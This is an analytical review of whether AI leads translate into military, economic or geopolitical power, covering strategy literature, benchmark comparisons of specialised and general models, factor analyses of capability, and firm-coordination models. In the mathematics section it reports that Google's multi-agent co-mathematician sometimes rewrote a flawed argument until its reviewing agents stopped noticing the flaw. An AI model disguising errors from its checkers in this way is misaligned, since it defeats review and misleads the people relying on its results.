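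According to Horowitz's adoption capacity theory, a military innovation spreads more slowly when it costs more and requires greater changes to an organisation. Britain invented the aircraft carrier in 1918, but its navy excelled at fighting with battleships and mainly used carriers to help them find targets. The United States and Japan used carriers as mobile airfields and transformed naval warfare. If every major power can obtain similar AI, success may likewise depend on who reorganises to use it.

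He also described the possibility that software for coordinating an entire battle would have no close commercial equivalent, and that a state could develop it in secret. The first state to do so might then keep its lead for longer. In a world of specialised systems, the most durable military leads may therefore come from the systems with the fewest uses outside war.

In a later essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz gave more reasons to expect AI to spread. Just knowing that someone else's algorithm works can help a rival build one, and computing was becoming cheaper. But he made a larger exception for AGI. In 2018 he had doubted that one country could get far enough ahead in AGI to secure its position before others caught up. Here he wrote that a general system able to write other algorithms would give its first owner a substantial advantage.

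By the time of the ChinaTalk interview, he doubted that AGI would arrive at a single moment. He worried instead that American companies would make the breakthroughs while their own government was slow to adopt them, so China might reach the same capabilities later but benefit from them sooner. Schneider suggested that after the Chinese company DeepSeek's success, a rival using distillation might need only three months to follow.

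Later evidence supports Horowitz's view on the speed of copying more than his hope that cheaper computing would let more competitors in. The Paris Peace Forum's figures show that computing power remains concentrated, and according to RAND's 2025 commentary, there is little chance that AI will let smaller powers leap ahead. OpenAI notes in a 2026 paper on international security that more general systems are increasingly replacing specialised functions. If this also happens in battle management, secret military systems may have fewer lasting leads, but the owners of the best general models could gain influence in many fields.

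A technology can also spread widely and still change who is powerful. OpenAI points out that general-purpose advances and long-term shifts in economic strength have often affected the global balance of power more than particular weapons have. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes an economic version of the dispute over whether a leader's advantage would become permanent or fade as rivals caught up.

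### What superior intelligence cannot do

Even a lasting lead may be worth less than it seems. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, a Perry World House paper, Weisiger (2025) considers what an army would gain from better and faster decisions.

He argues that better decisions have limits in war because an opponent can protect itself by being unpredictable. Suppose an attacker tosses a coin to choose between two routes and the defender can guard only one. The defender will choose correctly half the time, however intelligent it is. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on both deception and luck. If the Allies had understood the plan sooner, they might have surrounded the advancing army. A superior AI might find the best available gamble, but it could not remove the risk.

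An AI leader might instead spot the attackers once they began to move, or produce enough drones to guard both routes. Weisiger accepts that faster machines would give an army advantages, perhaps letting it overwhelm local defences with drones. But he expects the enemy to adapt, as both sides in Ukraine have done with jamming and nets. Drones also get destroyed, so an army's success would depend on how quickly its factories could replace them.

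Fearon adds that nobody can predict events that depend on vast amounts of missing information, such as whether a particular war will turn nuclear. AI may produce a brilliant weapon design, but people in many organisations with conflicting interests still have to agree on how to make and use it. More capable AI might eventually do some of this work itself, which could weaken this limit.

Military victory may not bring political control either. Weisiger notes that the United States had ample military power in Afghanistan and Iraq but could not impose the governments it wanted. He expects AI propaganda to meet similar resistance, since people who suspect manipulation may become more hostile. This is a strong argument that conquest would not be easy, but it applies less to a leader who only wants to stop rivals from competing.

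RAND's 2025 commentary argues that AI that sorts large amounts of information for commanders could be very useful, but may make them confidently wrong if it leaves out something important or presents information confusingly. Its example is the American warship Vincennes, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after a combination of human error and poor interface design. Better models may make fewer mistakes, but commanders still need to know when to trust them.

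### Rivals may misjudge each other

A balance of power is safer when states can see how strong each side is. They can count missiles and watch an aircraft carrier being built, but Horowitz warned in 2018 that they would find it hard to measure progress in AI and might assume the worst. Leads in different fields make the comparison even harder. If one state is ahead in cyber operations and another in biology, each may believe that its own field will decide a conflict, so both may expect to win.

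Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the RAND and Perry World House collection, thinks this uncertainty is more dangerous than AGI itself. She compares it to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union went through repeated crises while unsure of each other's strength and intentions. She proposes developing AGI quickly but more openly, with developers publishing test results and information about the chips and energy they use. She also hopes governments could use AGI to model how a crisis might escalate.

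But a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Brundage also thinks faster competition will encourage developers to neglect safety. He is more optimistic about tracking chips, because factories and large data centres are hard to hide. However, knowing where the chips are does not reveal how people use them, and inspectors would need new methods to check this without exposing military or commercial secrets.

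Deterrence may reduce the need for such precise comparisons. A state with secure nuclear forces does not have to know whether its rival's AI is 10% or 50% better if it is sure it could retaliate. Fearon suggests that cyber capabilities might make both sides more cautious, since neither could be certain that its weapons would work. That would help only if the two sides' capabilities were roughly equal and leaders recognised their uncertainty.

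Leaders may not recognise such a balance. Lindsay (2025) argues in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* that the main danger is overconfidence. In his view, war remains a costly form of bargaining between people willing to kill and die, and leaders who expect AI to bring an easy victory could stumble into a long war. Lindsay also puts the chance of AGI by 2041 at roughly zero, a much bolder claim than his warning requires.

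### The temptation to act early

A leader that expects to lose its advantage has a reason to act early, as in Sotala's example of competing AIs. A rival that expects to fall further behind may also want to attack while it still can. Brundage warns that a state could feel compelled to strike first if it believed, even wrongly, that an enemy's AI was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons.

Fear of what will happen if it waits can make a state willing to attack at much lower odds of success. Suppose a successful attack would gain the state 1 point and a failed one would lose it 50. If waiting is safe, the state should attack only if it is more than 98% sure of success. If waiting instead carries a 30% chance of a loss as bad as a failed attack, attacking becomes the better choice once the chance of success exceeds about 69%.

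Some American strategists are considering this kind of intervention. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, as well as preparations to copy or steal the technology if China gets there first. Chinese officials might read such an exercise as a sign that the United States had decided to attack, even if it had not.

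Horowitz considers a surprise attack over AGI very unlikely. The attacking country's leaders would have to believe that AGI brings a sudden jump in power, that coming second is worthless, and that they know exactly what to hit and when. If they had even slight doubts, they would probably rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power. Karl Mueller of RAND adds that China may be content to let American companies make the breakthroughs and then apply them faster.

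A leader also has less time to use its advantage than its lead suggests. If it is six months ahead in software but needs a year to build weapons that use that software, its rivals may have similar software before the weapons are ready. Cyber operations are an exception, because a state can use new software in them almost immediately.

Mueller suggests three ways to discourage an attack on AI development: protect the facilities, threaten to retaliate, and make peaceful competition more attractive by sharing information or technology. Protection is expensive because an attacker can target laboratories, power lines, chip factories or people. Threats work best when the victim can identify the attacker. Sabotage, theft and assassination are often deniable, so they may be more likely than an open strike. Schneider compares such covert attacks to Israel's long covert campaign against Iran's nuclear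 programme.

Automated weapons could also escalate a conflict before anyone had decided to start a war. Brundage calls this a flash war, after the 2010 "flash crash", in which share prices suddenly collapsed. Mueller thinks there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident. But that evidence comes from wars in which people had time to decide, so it would be less reassuring if governments let machines respond to one another.

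### Two leaders against the rest

Actors with different strengths can also combine to dominate everyone else. By the Paris Peace Forum's figures, the United States and China together control about 90% of AI computing capacity. According to RAND's 2025 commentary, the two are likely to set the conditions under which smaller countries develop and use AI.

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose a limited form of such cooperation, which they call an "AI cartel". Leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI visibly different from civilian AI, for example by using different hardware. This would make each side's military progress easier to judge. Companies would have a reason to join because outsiders could lose access to valuable markets. But the same threat would give members power over countries and companies that had no part in setting the rules.

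Smaller states would still have some ways to resist. The Paris Peace Forum argues that they could build competitive models by pooling their computers, data and researchers. Taiwan and the Netherlands could use their positions in the chip supply chain, and other nuclear powers would keep their own deterrents. The two leaders would also have trouble staying united, since either could gain by offering the excluded states a better deal.

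## Whether specialised systems can stay ahead of general ones

Leads in different fields can balance one another only while different actors hold them. If each new general model overtakes the best specialised systems in several fields, its developer may gain several leads at once. Shah expected general systems to overtake specialised ones in this way, and his prediction can now be checked against results from mathematics, programming and abstract puzzles.

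Some of the specialised systems in these contests were networks trained for one task. Others were general models with task-specific software built around them. The second kind usually improves when the underlying model does, so its owner may depend on the model's supplier.

### Mathematics

In July 2024 Google DeepMind tried two purpose-built systems on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, and had learned by trial and error which of its proofs passed the check. AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model that suggested points and lines to add to a diagram with a program that worked out what followed from them. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate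 the problems into formal language, and some solutions took up to three days.

A year later, an advanced version of Google's general model Gemini, running in Deep Think mode, solved five of the 2025 problems. It worked from the ordinary English text, kept to the students' time limit and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general model.

The comparison is loose because the problems differed between the two years. Google had also given Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning and a collection of worked solutions. Specialised systems had improved too. Aristotle, from the company Harmonic, also solved five of the 2025 problems and proved its answers in Lean. General models had matched the specialised systems by 2025 but had not clearly surpassed them.

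Epoch AI launched a harder test, FrontierMath, in response to the 2024 silver medal, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author later wrote problems for the test. The best score at launch was 2%. Mathematicians involved expected models to stay below 5% for years, but the models reached 10 to 25% within months. In May 2025 Epoch brought thirty mathematicians to Berkeley to write Tier 4, an even harder set of problems that a professional might give to a collaborator or an advanced postdoctoral researcher.

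In May 2026 a specialised system held the record on Tier 4. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes the system, a group of cooperating agents that Google built largely on its general model Gemini 3.1 Pro. It solved 23 of 48 problems (48%), while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone solved 19%. Epoch entered the problems itself, and Google's developers did not see them.

The agents could search the literature, run code, try several approaches at once and review each other's work. On a separate internal test, the co-mathematician turned a question about tilings into a logic problem that standard software could solve, while Gemini 3.1 Pro attempted it by theory alone, which was much harder. But some of the improvement may have come from extra computing, because the co-mathematician didn't have Epoch's usual limit on how much text a model can generate on each problem. An agent would also sometimes rewrite a flawed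 argument until the reviewing agents no longer noticed the flaw.

Four months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 97.6% for the company's new general model. Epoch AI had corrected the problems in the meantime. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) reports that a human review found errors in 42% of the 350 problems across all tiers. The changelog in Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists twelve Tier 4 problems corrected and seven removed.

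The correction is too small to explain the gap. Even if the co-mathematician had failed all seven of the removed problems, and Epoch had wrongly marked it down on all twelve of the corrected ones, its score on the new set would be 35 out of 41, or 85%. GPT-6 Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41.

Astra's score may also reflect OpenAI's access to the benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* disclosed that OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, had 28 of the 48 original problems and their solutions, while Epoch held back the other 20. Even if all seven removed problems came from those 20, 13 hidden problems remained. Astra failed only one problem on the whole benchmark, so it must have solved at least 12 of them. Anthropic's general model Claude Fable 5.1 scored 87.8% in OpenAI's table, also above the specialist's best case.

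Google's result shows that specialised software can greatly improve a general model, and OpenAI's shows that the next generation of general models can erase that advantage. Tier 4 scores cannot show whether a mathematical system built around Astra would beat Astra itself, because they have almost no room left to rise. LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that compiles Epoch's results, lists a score of 100% for another OpenAI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in a run that began on 29 September.

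### Programming and puzzles

OpenAI made a closer comparison in 2025, using two of its own models and the same contest. It had given one of them, o1-ioi, extra training in programming for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, and its researchers had designed a contest strategy by hand. The model wrote 10,000 programs for each part of a problem. Other software grouped the programs by their outputs, ranked them and chose 50 to submit.

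In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the level of the median contestant. When OpenAI later allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, just above the threshold for gold. The newer general model o3 scored about 396 with 50 submissions per problem and without the hand-designed strategy. On Codeforces, a competitive programming website, o3 was rated 2,724, compared with 2,214 for o1-ioi with its full strategy.

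During training, o3 learned to do some of what people had designed for o1-ioi. For example, it would write a simple but slow program and use its answers to check a faster one. OpenAI tested o3 after the contest rather than entering it live, but the result still illustrates how specialised software that makes up for a model's weakness loses value once developers train the model to overcome it.

The quickest reversal was on ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark of visual puzzles. Each puzzle gives a few examples of coloured grids changed by a hidden rule, which the solver must apply to a new grid. In early February 2026 Johan Land, an independent developer, scored 72.9% with a system that combined several ways of getting general models to solve and check the puzzles. Nine days later Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% at about $14 per puzzle, compared with $39 for Land's system. By September, OpenAI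 was reporting 95.0% for Astra and between 89% and 93% for four other general models.

In all three fields, software can check many of the answers automatically, so developers can give a model huge numbers of practice problems and reward it when it succeeds. They can train general models this way as well as specialised ones, and large companies have strong reasons to include mathematics and programming in the training of their main products. The reversals therefore do not prove that skill in one field carried over to another, because developers may have trained the general models hard in each.

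### Proteins, weather and robots

Specialised models are in a stronger position where progress depends on measurements of the physical world. AlphaFold 2 predicts the positions of a protein's atoms from its sequence of amino acids. In a blind test in 2020, many of its predictions were about as accurate as laboratory results. In 2024, AlphaFold 3 extended the method to proteins combined with DNA, drugs and other molecules.

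Google DeepMind's GraphCast is a weather forecasting model that learned from about four decades of global weather records. In 2023 it beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which produced that conventional forecast, began running its own AI model alongside it in 2025.

Most of the data relevant to specialised scientific systems is not text. A language model can learn from the web what a protein or a cyclone is, but AlphaFold learned from atomic positions that laboratories had measured over decades. New examples are also harder to produce, because checking a new protein structure may take months of laboratory work, whereas a developer can check a million computer programs automatically.

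Specialised models can also be much cheaper to run. GraphCast can produce a ten-day weather forecast in under a minute on one specialised chip. The forecast has forty six-hour steps, and for each step GraphCast predicts 227 values at about 1.04 million points around the globe, or roughly 236 million numbers. OpenAI charges $50 for a million tokens (short pieces of text) of Astra's output. Even if Astra could write each number as a single token, one step would cost about $11,800 and the whole forecast about $470,000.

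A general system can avoid that cost by calling the specialised model. Google designed its AI co-scientist, a research assistant built on Gemini, to use specialised models such as AlphaFold as tools. OpenAI says Astra can work directly in specialised scientific software, inspecting data and exploring results. A researcher may then interact only with the general assistant while a specialised model makes the prediction.

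How much power a specialised system gives its owner depends on who else can use it. Google DeepMind published the trained parameters of AlphaFold 2 and GraphCast, so any rival can connect these systems to its own general model.

In robotics, the line between specialised and general systems is less clear. A robot's control system has to turn camera images into movements many times a second, which rules out a model that takes minutes to respond. Records of robot movements are also scarce compared with text. Google's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, uses one model to plan the task and send instructions to another, which controls the robot's arms. Google adapted both from its general model, Gemini. This resembles Drexler's revised view, in which developers make specialised services out of a general model.

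The evidence that specialised models lead in these fields is indirect and fairly old. Developers compared AlphaFold and GraphCast with other specialised methods, not with a general model from late 2026. OpenAI's launch results for Astra include no test of protein structure, global weather or robot control. The cost and data arguments make it likely that specialised models still lead in protein structure and weather, but nobody seems to have compared them directly with current general models.

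### Measuring whether skills rise together

If one underlying ability drives performance in every field, a developer that raises it should gain in all of them. Researchers look for such an ability in a table of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. One method is factor analysis, which psychologists developed to study human intelligence. In its simplest form it assumes a single hidden ability:

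z = a × g + e

Here z is a model's score on one benchmark, in standard deviations from the average, and g is the model's general ability. The loading, a, measures how strongly the benchmark depends on that ability, and e covers everything else. If two benchmarks have loadings of 0.9 and 0.8, their scores should have a correlation of 0.72 across models. Analysts start with the correlations instead, find the loadings that fit them best, and check whether a second hidden ability would explain much of the remaining correlation.

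A related method, principal component analysis, looks for the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. If there are K benchmarks and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component accounts for this share of the variation:

share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

If every pair of twelve benchmarks had a correlation of 0.79, the first component would account for about 81% of the variation in scores. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found a similar share in real data from 96 model configurations that had scores on all of twelve benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor that accounted for 75% of the variation across 156 models and ten benchmarks.

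Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure that supports the same conclusion. The first component captures about half the variation in the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. All the benchmarks listed for this component have positive weights of similar size, so it measures something like overall ability. Epoch estimated many missing scores from those of similar models, which may have affected the figure.

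The second component was barely distinguishable from chance. Models that scored highly on it were good at working with software over many steps but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so Epoch named the component "Claudiness". *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, also found examples of specialised models, although one number predicted most scores well.

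### Why a common factor may be misleading

Epoch AI described two worlds that would produce almost the same benchmark scores. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, each skill needs its own work, but developers pay for all of them because customers want them all. Epoch took Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's concentration on programming had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. That evidence has since weakened, because Claude Fable 5.1 ranked second to Astra in OpenAI's table for FrontierMath Tier 4. However, the table does not show how much mathematical training Anthropic had added.

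This difference affects who gains power. In the deep world, a company could take the lead in several fields with one discovery. In the contingent world, it would need the money, data and staff to compete in each field separately, and a smaller rival that concentrated on one field might stay ahead there.

Pooling old and new models also inflates the common factor. Suppose two old models score 10 and 20 in mathematics, and 20 and 10 in programming. Two new models score 80 and 90 in mathematics, and 90 and 80 in programming. Across all four models the correlation is 0.96, because both new models beat both old ones in both subjects. But within each pair, the model that is better at mathematics is worse at programming. The overall correlation hides this difference, which would matter to a company choosing between the two new models.

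Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, which warns about this effect, reports a median correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks. The figure is 0.79 within a category such as coding and 0.68 between categories, though a later passage on the page swaps these two figures. Zhu tried to remove the effect by subtracting the part of each score that a model's release date would predict. This lowered the first factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common from 74.5% to 59.6%. Because there were so few models, the 95% interval for the change ran from a rise of about 5 points to a fall of 33. The adjustment may also remove real progress, since later models are better partly because developers have found better methods.

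Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, analysed successive periods separately. The first component accounted for 92% of the variation on four benchmarks among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards. Developers introduced models that reason at length before answering in the later period, so Krakauer suggests that abilities had begun to vary more independently. However, four models are far too few to establish a trend.

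Researchers also disagree about the number of factors. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes one earlier study with three factors (comprehension, language modelling and reasoning) and another that settled on two. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests, since an analysis can find only the abilities its tests cover. Zhu found a single dominant factor by the usual statistical rule, yet three factors predicted a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better. For tests based on paid professional work, a simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models, and three factors explained 81%. This advantage disappeared under some other prediction methods.

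One generation of a single developer's models shows how uneven progress can be. The table compares Astra with its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own figures:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific computing (Terminal-Bench Science) | 22.4% | 64.6% | 42.2 |
| Exploiting recent software flaws (ExploitBench, June–August 2026) | 5.5% | 39.0% | 33.5 |
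| Analysing programs without their source code (SRE-Bench) | 55.9% | 88.0% | 32.1 |
| Research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) | 83.0% | 97.6% | 14.6 |
| Genetics (GeneBench Pro) | 32.3% | 37.1% | 4.8 |
| Health (HealthBench Professional) | 60.5% | 63.4% | 2.9 |
| Life sciences (LifeSciBench) | 59.9% | 60.3% | 0.4 |

Every score rose, as a general factor would predict, but Astra barely improved on the life-science test. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* points out that a small gain on one benchmark may represent a large gain in ability, or the opposite. Even so, a rival in biology would have lost much less ground to Astra than a rival in cyber operations.

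### Uneven profiles and gaps in real work

Factor analysis explains differences between models, so it cannot detect a weakness that all models share. If every model scores zero on a test of long-term memory, the scores do not vary and the test does not affect the general factor. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al.) reports a similar case, in which GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new long-term memories, although GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics and in reading and writing.

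The International AI Safety Report 2026, which a large international group of experts wrote for governments, also called the abilities of leading systems "jagged". These systems could win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and still fail at tasks such as counting the objects in a picture or recovering from a simple mistake in a long piece of work. The report appeared in February, and some of these failures no longer occur in newer models, so it is worth testing a current model before relying on the report to judge a particular weakness.

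A comparison with people shows the unevenness more clearly. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), published shortly before Astra's release, replaced Epoch's single score with four. The best models ranked above every human group, including committees of experts, on tests of scientific knowledge. On abstract puzzles, they were probably above the average person but below experts. No single scale can place models both above and below the same experts. The data was sparse, with scores for only 6% of the possible combinations, and four of the ten runs placed the human groups somewhat differently.

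Some abilities may be missing from both the tests and the training data. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that behaviour alone reveals little about functions such as lifelong learning or monitoring one's own thinking, so models trained on records of behaviour learn them poorly. Benchmarks seldom test these functions, so the weaknesses go unnoticed. The paper proposes training on data about the brain, but the necessary datasets do not yet exist.

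*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) examines one cause of uneven competence more directly. The researchers trained a network on a task that relied on five simpler sums, so they knew exactly what it needed to calculate. The network learned the parts of the sums that mattered most for the task, while other parts became harder to find inside it. Many of its mistakes occurred near particular thresholds. The imperfect sums explained only some of the failures, and a large language model may behave differently.

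A single weakness can also cause a model to fail at a whole job. Suppose a project has ten steps and a model completes each with 95% reliability. If errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the model finishes the whole project correctly about 60% of the time. If its reliability on one step falls to 20%, that figure drops to about 13%, even though its average reliability across the ten steps is still 87.5%.

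Users may not know which step is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a system that performs well on average can be hard to use productively if people cannot tell which answers to trust. It draws on a 2023 experiment in which some management consultants used GPT-4. Their work improved on tasks that suited the model, but on a task chosen to be just beyond its abilities, they were less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without AI. GPT-4 is now very old, but errors are still hard to locate wherever a system's reliability varies.

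High scores on one kind of test may not predict which model people prefer. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) found that models' results on ARC-AGI puzzles followed a different pattern from their results on LMArena, a site where users compare answers. Preference is an imperfect measure of usefulness, since people may favour an agreeable answer over a correct one. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model that leads on a prominent benchmark will also lead on the tasks an actor needs done.

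### The case for specialisation

In *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025) argue that there are good reasons to prefer specialised systems even if general ones perform better. They count a system as specialised if outsiders can ask it to do only a few well-defined tasks, however complicated it is inside. By this definition, a company could turn a general model into a specialised service by letting customers use it only for translation.

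They first answer the strongest statistical argument for generality, which comes from Stein's paradox. Suppose ten laboratories each measure a different quantity once, with an expected squared error of 1. If each laboratory uses only its own measurement, the expected total squared error is 10. A formula that pulls all ten measurements towards a chosen point gives a lower expected total whatever the true values are, and the expected total falls to 2 if the true values all lie at that point. Learning about many things together can therefore work better than learning about each one separately, even when they seem unrelated.

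El-Mhamdi and colleagues reply that the combined method may need far more computing, and that pooled data can contain private or malicious material. The guarantee also covers only the total error. If nine quantities lie near the chosen point and the tenth is far away, pooling can make the estimate of the tenth worse. Similarly, a general model could have the lowest average error across many fields while a specialised model remained better in an unusual one. Protein structure and weather may be such fields.

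One case for specialisation rests largely on security. General models need huge and varied datasets, which makes text planted by an attacker harder to find. Large models also have more parameters for an attacker to influence, and long inputs give users more ways to get around a model's restrictions. Engineers can limit the damage by dividing a system into modules and giving each one only the access it needs. A translation module, for example, does not need access to a webcam or the internet. Other engineers can then study that module for years, as they have with SHA-256, a small program that produces digital fingerprints and is used by much of the world's software.

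None of the contests measured security, so Astra's victory in mathematics does not refute this argument. But a bank could get much of the protection that modules offer from a general model such as Astra by putting it behind a narrow interface and blocking its access to everything else. The model would still be very large and have whatever flaws its training data had introduced. A specialised model may have such flaws too, because, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues acknowledge, nobody can write a complete specification for tasks such as translation or recommending articles.

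The economic argument for specialised systems is weaker. It relies partly on Adam Smith's pin factory, where dividing the work into eighteen operations made workers more productive. Part of the gain came from simpler tasks and less time lost switching between them, but software can switch tasks almost instantly. The argument also relies on comparative advantage, which explains why a specialised service might keep its customers when the best general model is busy or expensive, but gives no reason to think the service would be better.

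Their last group of arguments is social. They compare companies that try to provide everything to the company towns of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, where one employer also ran the houses, shops and schools. They blame the decline of these towns partly on the difficulty of doing so many jobs at once. An AI company might avoid that difficulty if one model could do every job well, but its customers would have the same reason as the towns' residents to worry about depending on one company. They also warn that integrated services spread failures, as when foreign hackers broke into Microsoft's cloud in 2023 and put customers across many organisations at risk.

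These are good reasons for a hospital or an electricity company to choose a narrow system that its engineers can test thoroughly. Such systems could remain in use for years after a general model became more capable. Their makers would have a secure market, but little power over a rival willing to accept the risks of the stronger model.

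## When a lead in one field becomes power overall

An actor can be far ahead in one field and still lose to a rival that is fairly good at everything. The value of its lead depends on how badly its weak fields hold it back, and on whether it can improve them or find a partner who is strong in them. Economists have studied a similar problem in firms, where one faulty component or careless department can waste everyone else's work.

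### What specialists gain from working together

In Imas and colleagues' model, competence is the harmonic mean of skills. Coders with skills of (9, 1) and writers with skills of (1, 9) each have a competence of only 1.8 alone, but an even team of them has average skills of (5, 5) and so a competence of 5. To work out what a group could achieve, Imas and colleagues consider every average skill profile that some mix of its members would produce, a set they call the capability envelope.

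Leaving coordination aside, the envelope for coders and writers is a straight line from (9, 1) to (1, 9). A firm with three coders for every writer has average skills of 7 and 3, which gives it a competence of 4.2. So even with an uneven mix, a firm can do far better than any of its members would alone. Imas and colleagues call this gain mosaic intelligence.

A firm's output also depends on its size. Workers in a larger firm can divide the work more finely, but they spend more time in meetings and lose more information when they hand work over. In the model, coders and writers both have a coordination score of 0.75, at which output per worker is highest in a firm of six. Twelve specialists produce 59.5 units when split into two single-skill firms and 165.3 when split into two mixed firms. Merging the two mixed firms would lower the total to 158.9, because the extra coordination losses would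 outweigh the gains from dividing the work more finely.

Mixed teams can outperform an AI that is better than each of their members, because copies of one model share the same weaknesses. Imas and colleagues consider a general AI that is at least as competent as the average person working alone and can be copied by firms for a fixed cost. In their example, everyone keeps their job when this AI arrives, but the specialists' pay falls by about 30% because the copies increase supply and lower prices.

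The model describes firms that hire freely and compete on price, so it applies only loosely to states. A state cannot hire half of a rival's scientists whenever it needs to balance its own skills.

### Why better coordination could favour giant firms

The best size for a firm in the example follows from a short formula, in which c is the average coordination score of its members:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

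A score of 0.75 gives a best firm size of 6, 0.95 gives 34 and 0.99 gives 174. As the score approaches 1, the best size grows without limit. Above 1, a larger firm always produces more per member than a smaller one.

If AI agents reach a score of 1.1, a very large firm that uses ten times as many agents produces about 12.6 times as much, so each unit costs about a fifth less. The biggest firm can undercut all the others, and in a large enough market it ends up with almost all the production. Smaller firms can survive in niche markets, which have too few customers for a very large firm to benefit from its size.

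If every agent becomes twice as competent at individual tasks, firms of all sizes produce twice as much, so the best size for a firm stays the same. Better cooperation between agents increases the best size. A company whose agents were only moderately skilled, but cooperated much better than anyone else's, could therefore take over a large market.

AI agents could eventually coordinate better than people, because copies of a model can pass on their complete working state, whereas a person has to summarise, and the copies have no careers to protect. For now they coordinate poorly. Imas and colleagues cite estimates that ten times as many agents produce only about three to five times as much, although these estimates ignore the value of finishing sooner. They also cite tests in which multi-agent systems failed on 41 to 87% of tasks. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, attributes less than 10%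 of recent breakthroughs at the frontier to cooperation between agents.

Imas and colleagues also warn that regulation, limited computing capacity and competition between AI suppliers would probably stop one firm from taking over everything. Still, coordination may itself be a critical field, since a lead in it would make a company's other skills more productive. Such a lead would also strengthen whoever ran the coordinating layer of a patchwork AGI. Most benchmarks could easily miss it because they test one model at a time.

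### A specialist against a generalist

The harmonic mean is only one way to combine skills. The following illustration shows how much depends on that choice. Let a and b be an actor's strengths in two fields, and define its power as:

power = (½a^ρ + ½b^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ (rho) determines how easily strength in one field makes up for weakness in the other. Economists usually express this as the elasticity of substitution, which is 1/(1 − ρ). An actor can rely on its best field when the elasticity is high, but as the elasticity approaches zero, the actor is hardly stronger overall than it is in its worst field. Imas and colleagues' harmonic mean is the case where ρ is −1 and the elasticity is one half.

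Suppose a specialist has strengths of 9 and 1 and a generalist has 4 in both fields. The generalist's power is always 4, whatever the elasticity, because its strengths are equal. The specialist's power varies a great deal:

| ρ | Elasticity | Specialist's power | Strength in its best field needed to match the generalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unlimited | 5 | 7 |
| ½ | 2 | 4 | 9 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
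| −1 | ½ | 1.8 | No amount is enough |

On its own, the specialist is stronger than the generalist only if the elasticity is above 2. If the elasticity is 1, the specialist would have to raise its best skill from 9 to 16 to match the generalist. If the elasticity is one half, even an infinite lead in its best field would give it a power of only 2.

A field may also be critical because it matters more than the others. The formula gives both fields equal weight. If the specialist's best field instead has a weight of 0.85 and the other 0.15, the specialist's power rises to 4.1 with ρ at −1, slightly above the generalist's. Someone who claims that cyber operations will decide a war could mean that cyber strength makes up for weakness in other fields, or that the other fields will hardly matter. The two claims need different evidence.

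The elasticity also affects which skill a leader should improve next. With ρ at −1, the specialist can raise its power from 1.8 to 3.3 by improving its weak skill from 1 to 2, while improving its strong skill from 9 to 10 adds almost nothing. With ρ at 1, both improvements are worth the same. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) finds a related pattern in a model of the whole economy. If tasks depend on one another, investment goes to the tasks with little data, and automation spreads. If tasks can easily replace one another, the tasks with plenty of data may attract most of the investment and generate still more data, so automation could remain confined to a few strong fields.

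If the same holds for companies and states, they will try hardest to balance their strengths across fields in contests where a lead in one field is worth least. Specialists would be more likely to stay specialised where one strong field is enough.

### What research on bottlenecks suggests

The most relevant evidence on elasticity comes from economics, where Michael Kremer proposed a model of production in 1993 in which the qualities of all the tasks multiply. It is called the O-ring model, after the faulty seal involved in the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 (*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity*, 2025). Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives the example of a drummer who is mostly on the beat.

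Suppose a project has two tasks and fails if either one fails. A team that always succeeds at the first and succeeds at the second 25% of the time completes 25% of its projects. A team that succeeds at each 60% of the time completes 36%. The first team cannot catch up by improving at the first task, because it already succeeds at it every time.

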